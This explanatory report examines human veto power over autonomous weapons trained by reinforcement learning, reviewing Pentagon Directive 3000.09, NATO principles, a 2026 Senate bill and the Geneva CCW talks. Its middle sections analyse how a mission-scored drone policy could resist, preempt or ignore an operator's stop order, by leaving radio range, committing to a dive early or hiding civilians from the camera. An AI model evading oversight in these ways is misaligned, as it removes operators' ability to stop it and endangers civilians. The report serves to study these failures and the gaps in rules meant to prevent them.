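# Human control of weapons and AI agents trained on mission success

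## Human control and learned behaviour: the background

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some of these weapons let an operator veto an engagement, either by forbidding it or by stopping it after it has begun. Once the weapon is under way, this veto is the most concrete form that human control can take.

Reinforcement learning, a way of producing software by trial and scoring, complicates human control of weapons. It produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The score that shapes the policy often depends on whether the machine finished its task, and the task is left unfinished when an operator stops an engagement. Whether a veto stays meaningful after training has rewarded the system for completing the mission depends partly on what the operator can do and partly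 on what the training scored. Lawyers and campaigners supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing the operator's role, and computer scientists supplied it for the training.

### In, on and out of the loop

In engineering, a "loop" is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the term in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out three positions a human can have relative to the loop for weapons.

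A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a person's command. One example is the Reaper, an armed drone that British crews fly remotely. The British government told parliament in 2012 that all use of the Reaper's weapons depends on commands from the flight crew. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, reprints this answer.

With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission unaided, with an operator who steps in if something goes wrong. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. That operating procedure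 puts the operator in the loop, even though the drones are engineered to work with the operator on the loop.

A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without human input. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. People decide when and where to launch it but have no part in choosing the target after that.

For a veto, the most important difference between the first two positions is what happens when the operator does nothing. The attack is prevented if the operator is in the loop, but goes ahead if the operator is on the loop. An attack also goes ahead when an operator on the loop is distracted, four seconds late, or cut off by jamming. Some American commanders have nonetheless wanted to move from the first position to the second. DiNapoli cites General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American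 air defence command, who told senators in 2020 that "human on the loop" would allow decisions "at the speed of relevance".

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the loop terms altogether, because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it, watching, if the loop is only keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned robot wingmen, since a human pilot would give the orders and the aircraft would carry them out. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the idea of a veto, which concerns one engagement at a time. The relevant loop then runs from the selection of a target to the point of no return, after which nobody can stop the engagement.

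DiNapoli's other complaint, that the loop terms set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, is harder to answer. Someone who approves every target on a screen without looking still counts as in the loop. Human Rights Watch had already encountered this problem in 2012, and it classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its on-the-loop supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent.

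### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" was an attempt to supply that minimum. It comes from the paper that Article 36 published in April 2013. A British minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that it was only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, and that this would be lawful if the system properly assessed the legal requirements. Article 36 pointed out that some person always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

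The group therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with an informed operator, a positive human action to start the attack and someone accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control had to amount to more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. By the 2013 standard, a person who could only interrupt attacks that the weapon started itself would not have meaningful control, even if the stop button worked perfectly.

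UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" was spreading without its last three words. Some people took the shortened phrase to mean control over weapon systems in general, and others took it to mean control over certain functions. The missing words are the part of the phrase most relevant to a veto, because a veto acts on an individual attack.

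The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build each system so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. Article 36 wanted international law to prohibit weapons that failed its standard, whereas the Pentagon wanted a requirement that designers could meet in different ways for different weapons. Autonomous weapons can satisfy the Pentagon's requirement without a person approving each engagement. As Just Security recounts, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that they had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

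The United States has also objected repeatedly to the word "control" in multilateral meetings. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch defend the word, arguing that it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The distinction matters for a veto because an operator can correctly judge that a strike should stop and have no means of stopping it. DiNapoli thinks the two sides are closer than they sound, and argues that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control piecemeal and should adopt it openly.

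People have long lost some control over a weapon when they release it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of an expert archer, who has meaningful control over an arrow through the skill to set up the shot and wait for a lull in the wind. That control weakens as more time passes between the decision and its effect, and as more can go wrong in between. If the arrow had stabilisers that steered it back to its programmed path, no human would be controlling it in flight, but it would still be following human intent. A learned policy can do far more after release than correct a course. It can search, wait, pick a route and decide when to commit, and how it does each of these depends on how its developers trained it.

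### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, developers specify how to score a system's behaviour and a training process finds behaviour that scores highly, whereas in ordinary programming someone writes the behaviour directly. For example, developers might train a small drone to find one radar truck on a test range and dive into it, while an operator watches its video with a stop button within reach.

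At each step, say once a second, the drone is in some **state**, which consists of its position, speed and battery level, the truck's location, and whether the operator has pressed stop. The drone's sensors report only part of this, since the camera has to find the truck first. The drone then takes an **action**, such as turning, climbing or starting its dive. The **policy**, usually a neural network, takes the sensor readings as input and outputs the action. After each action, the training program issues a **reward**, which is a number. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 100 at the step when the drone hits the truck and 0 at every other step. An **episode** is one complete attempt, from launch until the drone hits the truck, crashes, runs out of battery or is stopped.

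Training aims at the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The **discount factor**, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and the sum G is the return. With γ at 0.99, a hit at r₂₀ contributes 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82, and a hit at r₄₀ contributes about 67. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end. In this task it also makes a hit twenty seconds earlier worth about 15 points more, even before an operator is added.

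The developers run the drone through many thousands of episodes, nearly always in a simulator. At first its actions are close to random and most episodes earn nothing, but occasionally the drone hits the truck by chance. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions leading up to a high return become more likely in similar states and those leading up to a low return become less likely, which raises the average return.

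Training reinforces the whole chain of actions that led to a hit. Both the final dive and a turn made half a minute earlier, towards the road where trucks tend to park, become more likely. So does anything else that regularly helped cause a hit, including behaviour the developers never thought of. When training ends, the developers normally freeze the network and load it onto the real drone. The reward is calculated only in the simulator, not on board the drone.

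### The mission score as a proxy

A mission success metric is a reward or score that tracks completion of the assigned task, in this case a hit on the truck. The commander wants the hit only if the truck is still a working radar and not a decoy, no ambulance is parked next to it, no ceasefire has started, and the air raid that needed the radar out of the way is still going ahead. If any of these conditions fails, the simple scheme still awards 100 for the hit.

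Developers can add terms to the reward, such as a large penalty for harm to civilians, but this helps only in situations the simulator contains, and some of what a commander has to weigh has no agreed number. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 argued that nobody can explain where harm becomes excessive, and that deciding this takes a moral judgment. Making the penalties enormous doesn't solve the problem, because a drone trained that way may learn to circle until its battery runs out. The Department of Defense expressly says that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

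A veto can account for some of what the score leaves out, as when an operator sees an ambulance and stops the strike. The veto therefore matters most in episodes where the score conflicts with what the commander wants. In those episodes, the agent scores higher by striking unless someone has designed the score otherwise.

### Resisting, preempting and ignoring a veto

Suppose the drone hits the truck even though the operator wanted it to stop. One possibility is that the policy *resists* the veto: the order arrives in time for the drone to break off, but the policy has learned to act against it. The drone might drop behind a hill where a second radio order cannot reach it, or hold its course because doing so after a stop signal scored better in training than turning away.

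A policy that *preempts* the veto would obey one that came in time, but it acts in ways that make a timely veto less likely. The drone may begin its dive so early that it can no longer abort by the time the operator has made sense of the video. Or it may approach from a side that keeps the ambulance out of the camera's view, so the operator sees no reason to veto the strike. This behaviour is hard to investigate because the drone's log can show that it obeyed every veto that arrived in time.

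The policy may also never have learned to respond to the veto. If the simulator contained no operator, the stop signal never varied during training and was never linked to any action. Training therefore hasn't determined how the network will respond when the signal comes, and the weapon may well continue its dive. To the operator this looks just like resistance, but the cause is an omission from training, which gave the policy no incentive to resist.

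Experiments can separate these cases. If the drone behaves identically with the stop signal on and off, the policy is probably ignoring it. Early dives are harder to interpret, because discounting also rewards speed, as would simulated air defences. Developers could retrain the drone without stops in the simulator and compare the two versions. If the new version dives just as early, vetoes in training did not cause the early dives, although the operator still has no more time to stop the drone. If it dives later, the vetoes probably did cause them.

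A policy can do any of these things without wanting anything. Suppose that a stop in training ends the episode with no reward, and that two approaches both reach the truck after 30 steps, when a hit is worth about 74. A high approach gives the simulated operator a long, clear view, and the operator stops three attempts in ten, so the average return is about 52. A low approach behind trees shows the operator the scene only at the last moment, and the operator stops one attempt in ten, so the average is about 67. Training therefore makes the low approach more likely. The policy need not contain any representation of the operator or any attitude to being stopped. The effect comes entirely from the two averages, which depend on the score the developers chose, perhaps without much thought, for a stopped episode.

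## What the Pentagon directive and NATO's principles require

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's agencies, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

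The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The drone that hunts a radar truck could belong to either class. If the operator selects a particular truck, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if its software tracks the truck, times the attack and steers the dive. If the operator sends it to find any truck of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the department does not count a model of vehicle as a specific group.

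### What operators must be able to do

The duty to allow appropriate levels of human judgment does not require a veto. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment even if nobody can recall the weapon after launch.

The directive's glossary includes the veto as a feature of one kind of autonomous weapon, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Such a system is designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. The directive does not require designers to build this kind of weapon, but they have an incentive to, because some supervised weapons can skip the department's senior review.

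The definition suits a gun that defends a ship against a stream of missiles. If the gun starts firing at the wrong object, its operator may be able to stop it before it does much harm. A drone that dives into its target does all its damage at once, so its operator has to act while the drone can still be stopped. The department does not specify how long an operator should have. It also does not define "unacceptable" damage, although its definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

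The directive sets some requirements for every weapon it covers, supervised or not. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, the display must give transparent feedback on the weapon's status, and operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements concern what operators know and which controls they use, so a drone with a well-labelled stop button probably meets them even if its policy tends to commit it to a dive before anyone can reach the button.

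The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under the principle called "governable", the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". This is narrower than a veto, because an operator may also need to stop a weapon that is working as intended, such as when a ceasefire has begun or an ambulance has pulled up beside its target. Someone also has to notice the unintended behavior, and a drone that has learned to approach behind trees gives its operator little sign of it.

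### Limits of time and place

Under the clause closest to an automatic veto, a weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander gives the drone ten minutes to operate in an area two kilometres on each side. With five seconds left, it detects a truck that it needs eight seconds to reach. The drone must break off or request the operator's approval to continue. In this case, the attack stops if the operator doesn't reply, as it would with a human in the loop.

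The Department of Defense's 2012 version was weaker because it mentioned only the timeframe and let the weapon "seek" operator input, where the 2023 text uses "obtain". A drone with a jammed radio could satisfy the 2012 wording by sending a request that nobody receives, but under the current wording it has to stop because it cannot obtain input. However, the 2023 text is looser about testing and training, which previously had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required and now need only provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

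The clause restrains only slow engagements, so a learned policy that strikes early never reaches the time limit. Discounting already makes an early hit worth more than a late one, and a training penalty for running over time would add to the pressure to strike early. Developers could comply fully with the clause and end up with a drone that leaves its operator less time than before.

The 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage new targets by themselves. A weapon that did not meet this condition needed approval from senior officials. The 2023 text omits this design requirement, though a semi-autonomous weapon with a mode meant for autonomous operation still needs senior review unless an exemption applies.

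### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the development decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the fielding decision.

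Before development, they verify that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will end an engagement, or get operator input, if it cannot stay within its limits. At that stage the developers may not have trained the policy that will fly the weapon. The checklist for fielding requires a demonstration that operators can exercise appropriate judgment, clear procedures for deactivating functions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It does not repeat the item about ending engagements, and it does not cover how often operators had time to stop an attack.

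An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Retraining the drone on new data may shift its policy from a high approach to a low one without changing the network's structure or the surrounding code. Whether that change is substantial is a matter of judgment, and a working group of officials from across the department can advise on it.

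Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions that matter most for a veto cover operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, in defence. These weapons may protect crewed installations and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which threats arrive too fast or in too large a number to handle one by one. Since 2023 they may also protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, and they may be networked with the site they defend rather than located on it.

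There is a good argument for these exemptions, since the targets are missiles and drones and a late interception can kill the people the weapon is protecting. But the exemption depends on an operator supervising the weapon, and supervision is weakest in these attacks because an operator with thirty drones approaching may have only a second or two for each. The weapon must still meet the directive's general design duties, and officials must document why it is exempt. However, the three senior officials never examine whether the operator could really intervene.

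Any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirement for a weapon in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklists but not the underlying duties, so a weapon fielded under a waiver must still allow for human judgment and end engagements that overrun. The 2012 directive expressly barred officials from waiving the legal review. The current waiver clause contains no such bar, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires legal reviews.

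Directive 3000.09 also does not apply to mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. A learned agent that disables an enemy's air defence network by cyberattack could finish before its operator reacts, just as the drone could, but the directive would not govern it. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably include software that only recommends targets to a human crew. If the crew starts approving those recommendations without checking them, the directive's rules on autonomy would not address this.

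### Whether a preempted veto counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes human error, jamming, coding errors and "faulty human-machine interaction". Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

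These definitions predate any public case of a fielded weapon whose policy had learned to preempt a veto, and they do not clearly settle such a case. Suppose the drone flies low behind trees and hits a working enemy radar with nobody else nearby. Its operator sees the truck one second before the point of no return. The operator would have allowed the strike but had no time to decide.

The weapon's developers could argue that nothing failed. The drone disobeyed no order and hit the kind of target its commander sent it to hit, within the permitted time and area. Its behaviour was hardly unintended either, since the developers chose a reward that favoured quick hits and saw the drone fly low in their own tests. The flight also met both of the department's aims, which are to have few unintended engagements and to complete the mission.

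A critic could reply that the department accepted the drone as an operator-supervised weapon, so its intended functionality includes the operator's chance to intervene. The low approach took that chance away, which is a failure even when the operator has no need to intervene. The developers wanted quick hits, but not hits too quick to supervise. On this reading, the behaviour was unintended even though it appeared in tests, because nobody had recognised that it prevented the operator from using the veto.

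If an ambulance were beside the truck and the strike caused more civilian harm than the rules of engagement allow, it would be an unintended engagement by the department's own definition, and the developers would find it hard to deny a failure. They could still blame the operator for reacting too slowly, since the list of causes includes human error. If investigators agreed, the operator would get more training and the policy would stay the same. A strike after a ceasefire is harder to classify. The commander intended to hit the truck when the drone took off but no longer did when it struck, and the definition does not specify which moment counts.

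The critic's reading is better for operator-supervised weapons, because the glossary defines them partly by the operator's ability to intervene. The argument is much weaker for an autonomous weapon that officials approved for use without supervision, or for a semi-autonomous one whose operator chose the target before launch. Nobody promised a veto after launch in those cases, so the lack of one is not obviously a loss of function.

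Even for a supervised weapon, the argument would be easier to win if the requirement included a number. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief AI officer responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" that put the ethical principles into practice. They could require, for example, that operators get eight seconds with a clear view of the target before the point of no return in at least 95 per cent of trials. A policy that regularly left operators one second would then fail on either reading.

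### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to military AI in general, so they cover the cyber tools and targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

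NATO's wording on governability closely follows the Pentagon's principle of the year before. AI applications should keep to their intended functions and allow for appropriate human-machine interaction. People should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The phrase about human-machine interaction slightly supports the critic of the low approach, since an interaction that lasts one second is hard to call appropriate. Otherwise the text has the same gap as the American one, because NATO does not say whether "unintended behaviour" covers a policy that did what its training rewarded.

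NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, keeping the six principles but putting more weight on applying them, partly through a network of testing facilities across the alliance. A Data and AI Review Board, which NATO set up in 2022, had already begun work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

NATO's principles have less force than the Pentagon directive. They are a political commitment among governments, which mostly buy and field weapons under their own national rules. NATO has no equivalent of the American senior review, in which officials can refuse to let a particular weapon proceed. If an ally fielded a drone with an unusable veto, other members might question the decision, but the principles give nobody the power to withdraw the drone.

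### The Senate's proposal for the fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing much of Directive 3000.09 into law through its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the proposal's text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The 2023 directive was still in force at that point.

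The House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version would order updates to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, but the advocacy group ARI criticises the House draft for not strengthening human oversight (*Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to limit debate on taking it up received 50 votes to 46, short of the sixty needed. Another attempt to bring it to the floor followed on 27 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to the leaders of both armed services committees about the bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Presidents signed the previous five annual defence acts in the second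 half of December, after negotiators had merged the two chambers' texts, so the Senate's section on autonomous weapons could still change or be dropped.

The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) goes further than the directive on vetoes. It would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that commanders or operators can intervene in or terminate a weapon's use of force "at all stages during mission execution". Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, and fail-safes would have to let them take manual control if an enemy jammed or deceived it. The weapon would also record its target selection, its decision logic and the operator's actions.

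The committee qualified these duties heavily. All of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision, termination and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". Such a rule is meant to make designers provide for a human veto, but the last phrase lets their design limit when the veto applies. A contractor could say that a drone that commits to an attack within one second has no appropriate moment for termination. If a policy's learned behavior counts as part of the system's design, training that makes a weapon commit sooner would also weaken the duty to make it stoppable.

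The bill is also narrower than the directive in places. It would exempt supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks from both its human-judgment requirements and its review, while the directive exempts them only from the review. The bill also drops the condition that such weapons be defending an installation or platform with people on it. And it would not treat a weapon as autonomous solely because its terminal guidance acquires and tracks a class of target that an operator designated before launch. The bill might therefore not cover the drone sent after any truck of a certain model, which is autonomous under the directive. The directive could still cover it, but only as long as the department chose to keep that definition.

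In place of the present three approvals, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the secretary designates, would verify each weapon in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But verification would start before prototyping and expire after three years, so reviewers would eventually re-examine a policy that developers had retrained several times. The section has no direct counterpart to the waiver for urgent need, although the committee added that nothing in it should prevent the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis or war.

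An incident repository modelled on aviation safety reporting may be the most useful provision for detecting preempted vetoes. The department would collect reports of malfunctions, near misses, anomalous behaviour and "human-machine interaction failures affecting command or operator control". The last category could include cases in which an operator had one second to decide. A single such report proves little, since the operator may have been distracted or the truck may have come into view late. But two hundred reports, matched with the weapon's own records, could show that one version of a policy regularly leaves operators less time than the previous one. Supervised defensive weapons would probably have to report as well, because the committee's exemption for them does not cover the repository.

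## The Geneva talks and the dispute over what control means

The Pentagon's directive and NATO's principles do not bind Russia, China or most other states outside the alliance. The broadest attempt at common rules takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

### The convention and its consensus rule

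The convention is mostly procedural. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, which states join individually. The first three, from 1980, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A fourth, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people. Campaigners often cite it because governments agreed on it before such lasers had become ordinary equipment. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

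The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The rule keeps the big military powers in the talks, since nobody can outvote them, but it can also leave the talks without a result, as in 2011, when the parties failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions. By then the states that wanted a ban had written their own treaty outside the convention, without the United States, Russia or China.

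The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group is open to every party (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same text.

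The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### What changed in the text

The report's definition covers any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that is "capable of" picking out and attacking a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the looser phrase "operating together" could bring in parts of a sensor network merely because they can feed data to a weapon.

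The word "capable" in the definition is important for supervised weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone that can find and hit a radar truck unaided would therefore remain an autonomous weapon even if an operator were watching and could stop it. The chair also explained that a weapon still meets the definition if it is limited to a category of targets but picks its own within that category. This covers a drone sent after any truck of a certain model, as does the Pentagon's directive.

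The wording on control changed more. The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. In the last week of talks, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" and moved the contextual factors into a separate paragraph. Delegates argued about the proposal at length, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

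Israel supported the change because some readers took the old phrase to mean continuing human control over a weapon in operation. Britain argued that people are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Pakistan objected that "control" on its own might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the new word order because it regarded the existing wording as already a major concession. It would consider the change if the surrounding paragraphs still described what people had to be able to do. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to put "human" before both nouns.

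The new order was still in place a week later, when the chair presented the report and described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). During that last week, the chair had proposed a sentence that let human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan objected to this condition because a commander could make the determination before launch and then have no further duty.

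Other provisions were dropped, including a paragraph in the December draft against states making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair removed it on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

### Four measures and a policy that avoids vetoes

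The December draft listed measures states should use to ensure human judgement and control. Later drafts kept most of them but changed the wording. The measures would differ greatly in their effect on an AI agent that learned before deployment to avoid vetoes.

Under the December draft, those responsible for using a weapon must be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. A learned habit does not by itself make effects hard to anticipate. If the drone takes the low approach behind trees in every test, its commander can predict its flights fairly well.

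The prediction becomes a problem when it depends on the operators' veto. Suppose an ambulance is standing next to the truck in five of every hundred missions. If the drone comes in high, operators notice and stop four of those five strikes. If it comes in low, they stop only one, so the commander should expect four strikes beside an ambulance per hundred missions instead of one. The measure would catch the policy if the commander was still using the figure for the high approach and so anticipated the wrong effects, but not if the commander knew the correct figure and judged the strikes lawful anyway. The word "controlled" adds less than it seems to, because the draft counted limits set before launch as a way of controlling effects.

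**Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements** restrict the damage a weapon can do, but not how it behaves within those limits. For example, the low approach fits easily within an area two kilometres on each side and a flight of ten minutes.

Limiting targets can at least reduce how often an operator needs to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. By July 2026 the chair's draft no longer contained the restriction. Even with the restriction, the ambulance problem would remain, because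 the truck is military by nature and the ambulance is only next to it.

The limit on the number of engagements comes closer to a veto. Norway's delegate argued that requiring a weapon to get some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of attacks would keep it in line with its commander's intent. If an aircraft carries six missiles and is limited to one engagement, an operator who did not stop the first strike could still refuse the second. The limit changes nothing for the diving drone, which destroys itself in its first engagement. The chair's last-week proposal left out the number of engagements, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC, among others, asked for it to be restored.

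The December draft ruled out significant changes to mission parameters by the system itself "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning". In real-time learning, the weapon keeps adjusting its own policy while in use. A drone that learned in the field to search beyond its assigned area would break this rule, but learning to fly lower might not, because the commander set an area, a time and a type of target, with no limit on altitude.

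The clause does not cover learning that ended before deployment, because a frozen network modifies nothing in flight. Even if the commander made eight seconds of clear view a mission parameter, a drone that dived after one second would disobey the parameter without modifying it, so the clause still would not apply. The clause was written for weapons that change after people approve them, and the drone already used the low approach when they approved it.

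The wording around the clause also changed. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 worried about the word "significantly". The chair's September revision used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" seemed unhelpfully ambiguous. Neither "significantly" nor "material" comes with a threshold. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, since an update might be lawful if it stayed within limits that people had set in advance.

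On the day of adoption, Türkiye also stated for the record that it understood the paragraph to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The low approach is navigation, and if the simulator contained air defences, flying behind trees is also self-protection. Türkiye spoke only for itself, but its interpretation would be very useful to a developer defending the drone.

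The December version says states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy this provision with a drone that has no stop button but destroys itself when its battery runs low.

If a weapon has a stop button, whether it allows a "timely" stop depends on when the measurement begins. An engineer might measure from the operator's command to the drone's response. A policy that ignores the stop signal or resists it by flying out of radio range would fail this test. The drone that dives early would pass, because it responds within half a second to any command that arrives before the point of no return. But the same drone would fail if the time were measured from the moment the operator could first understand the scene. The second measure is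 better, because a fast response is of little use if the operator understands the scene too late to stop the weapon.

Neither reading of control covers a drone that approaches from the side where the ambulance is out of view. Its operator may have ten seconds and a working abort button but see no reason to press it.

Participants disagreed about how binding these measures would be. Israel treated them as practical tools for use where appropriate, and said that the United States and South Korea shared its understanding. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC regarded them as a bare minimum that set no figure for the size of an area or the length of a mission, and thought they would become meaningless if states could choose among them. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

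The provisions of the July draft most likely to reveal the low approach were outside these four measures. They called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for weapons whose operation people could predict, trace and explain. A tester following them might ask why the drone tends to use the trees, which the four measures do not require.

### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The second recommendation was contentious. Support for negotiations had been growing for a year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Halfway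 through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and had warned in September that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the expert group's text a sufficient foundation, although it did not reflect all the progress states had made.

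Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should choose the forms and methods of control. Türkiye did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. Reuters reported in March, in a story carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States both argued existing law was enough. Britain and China said before the conference that they wanted a new mandate acceptable to all, without committing to a treaty.

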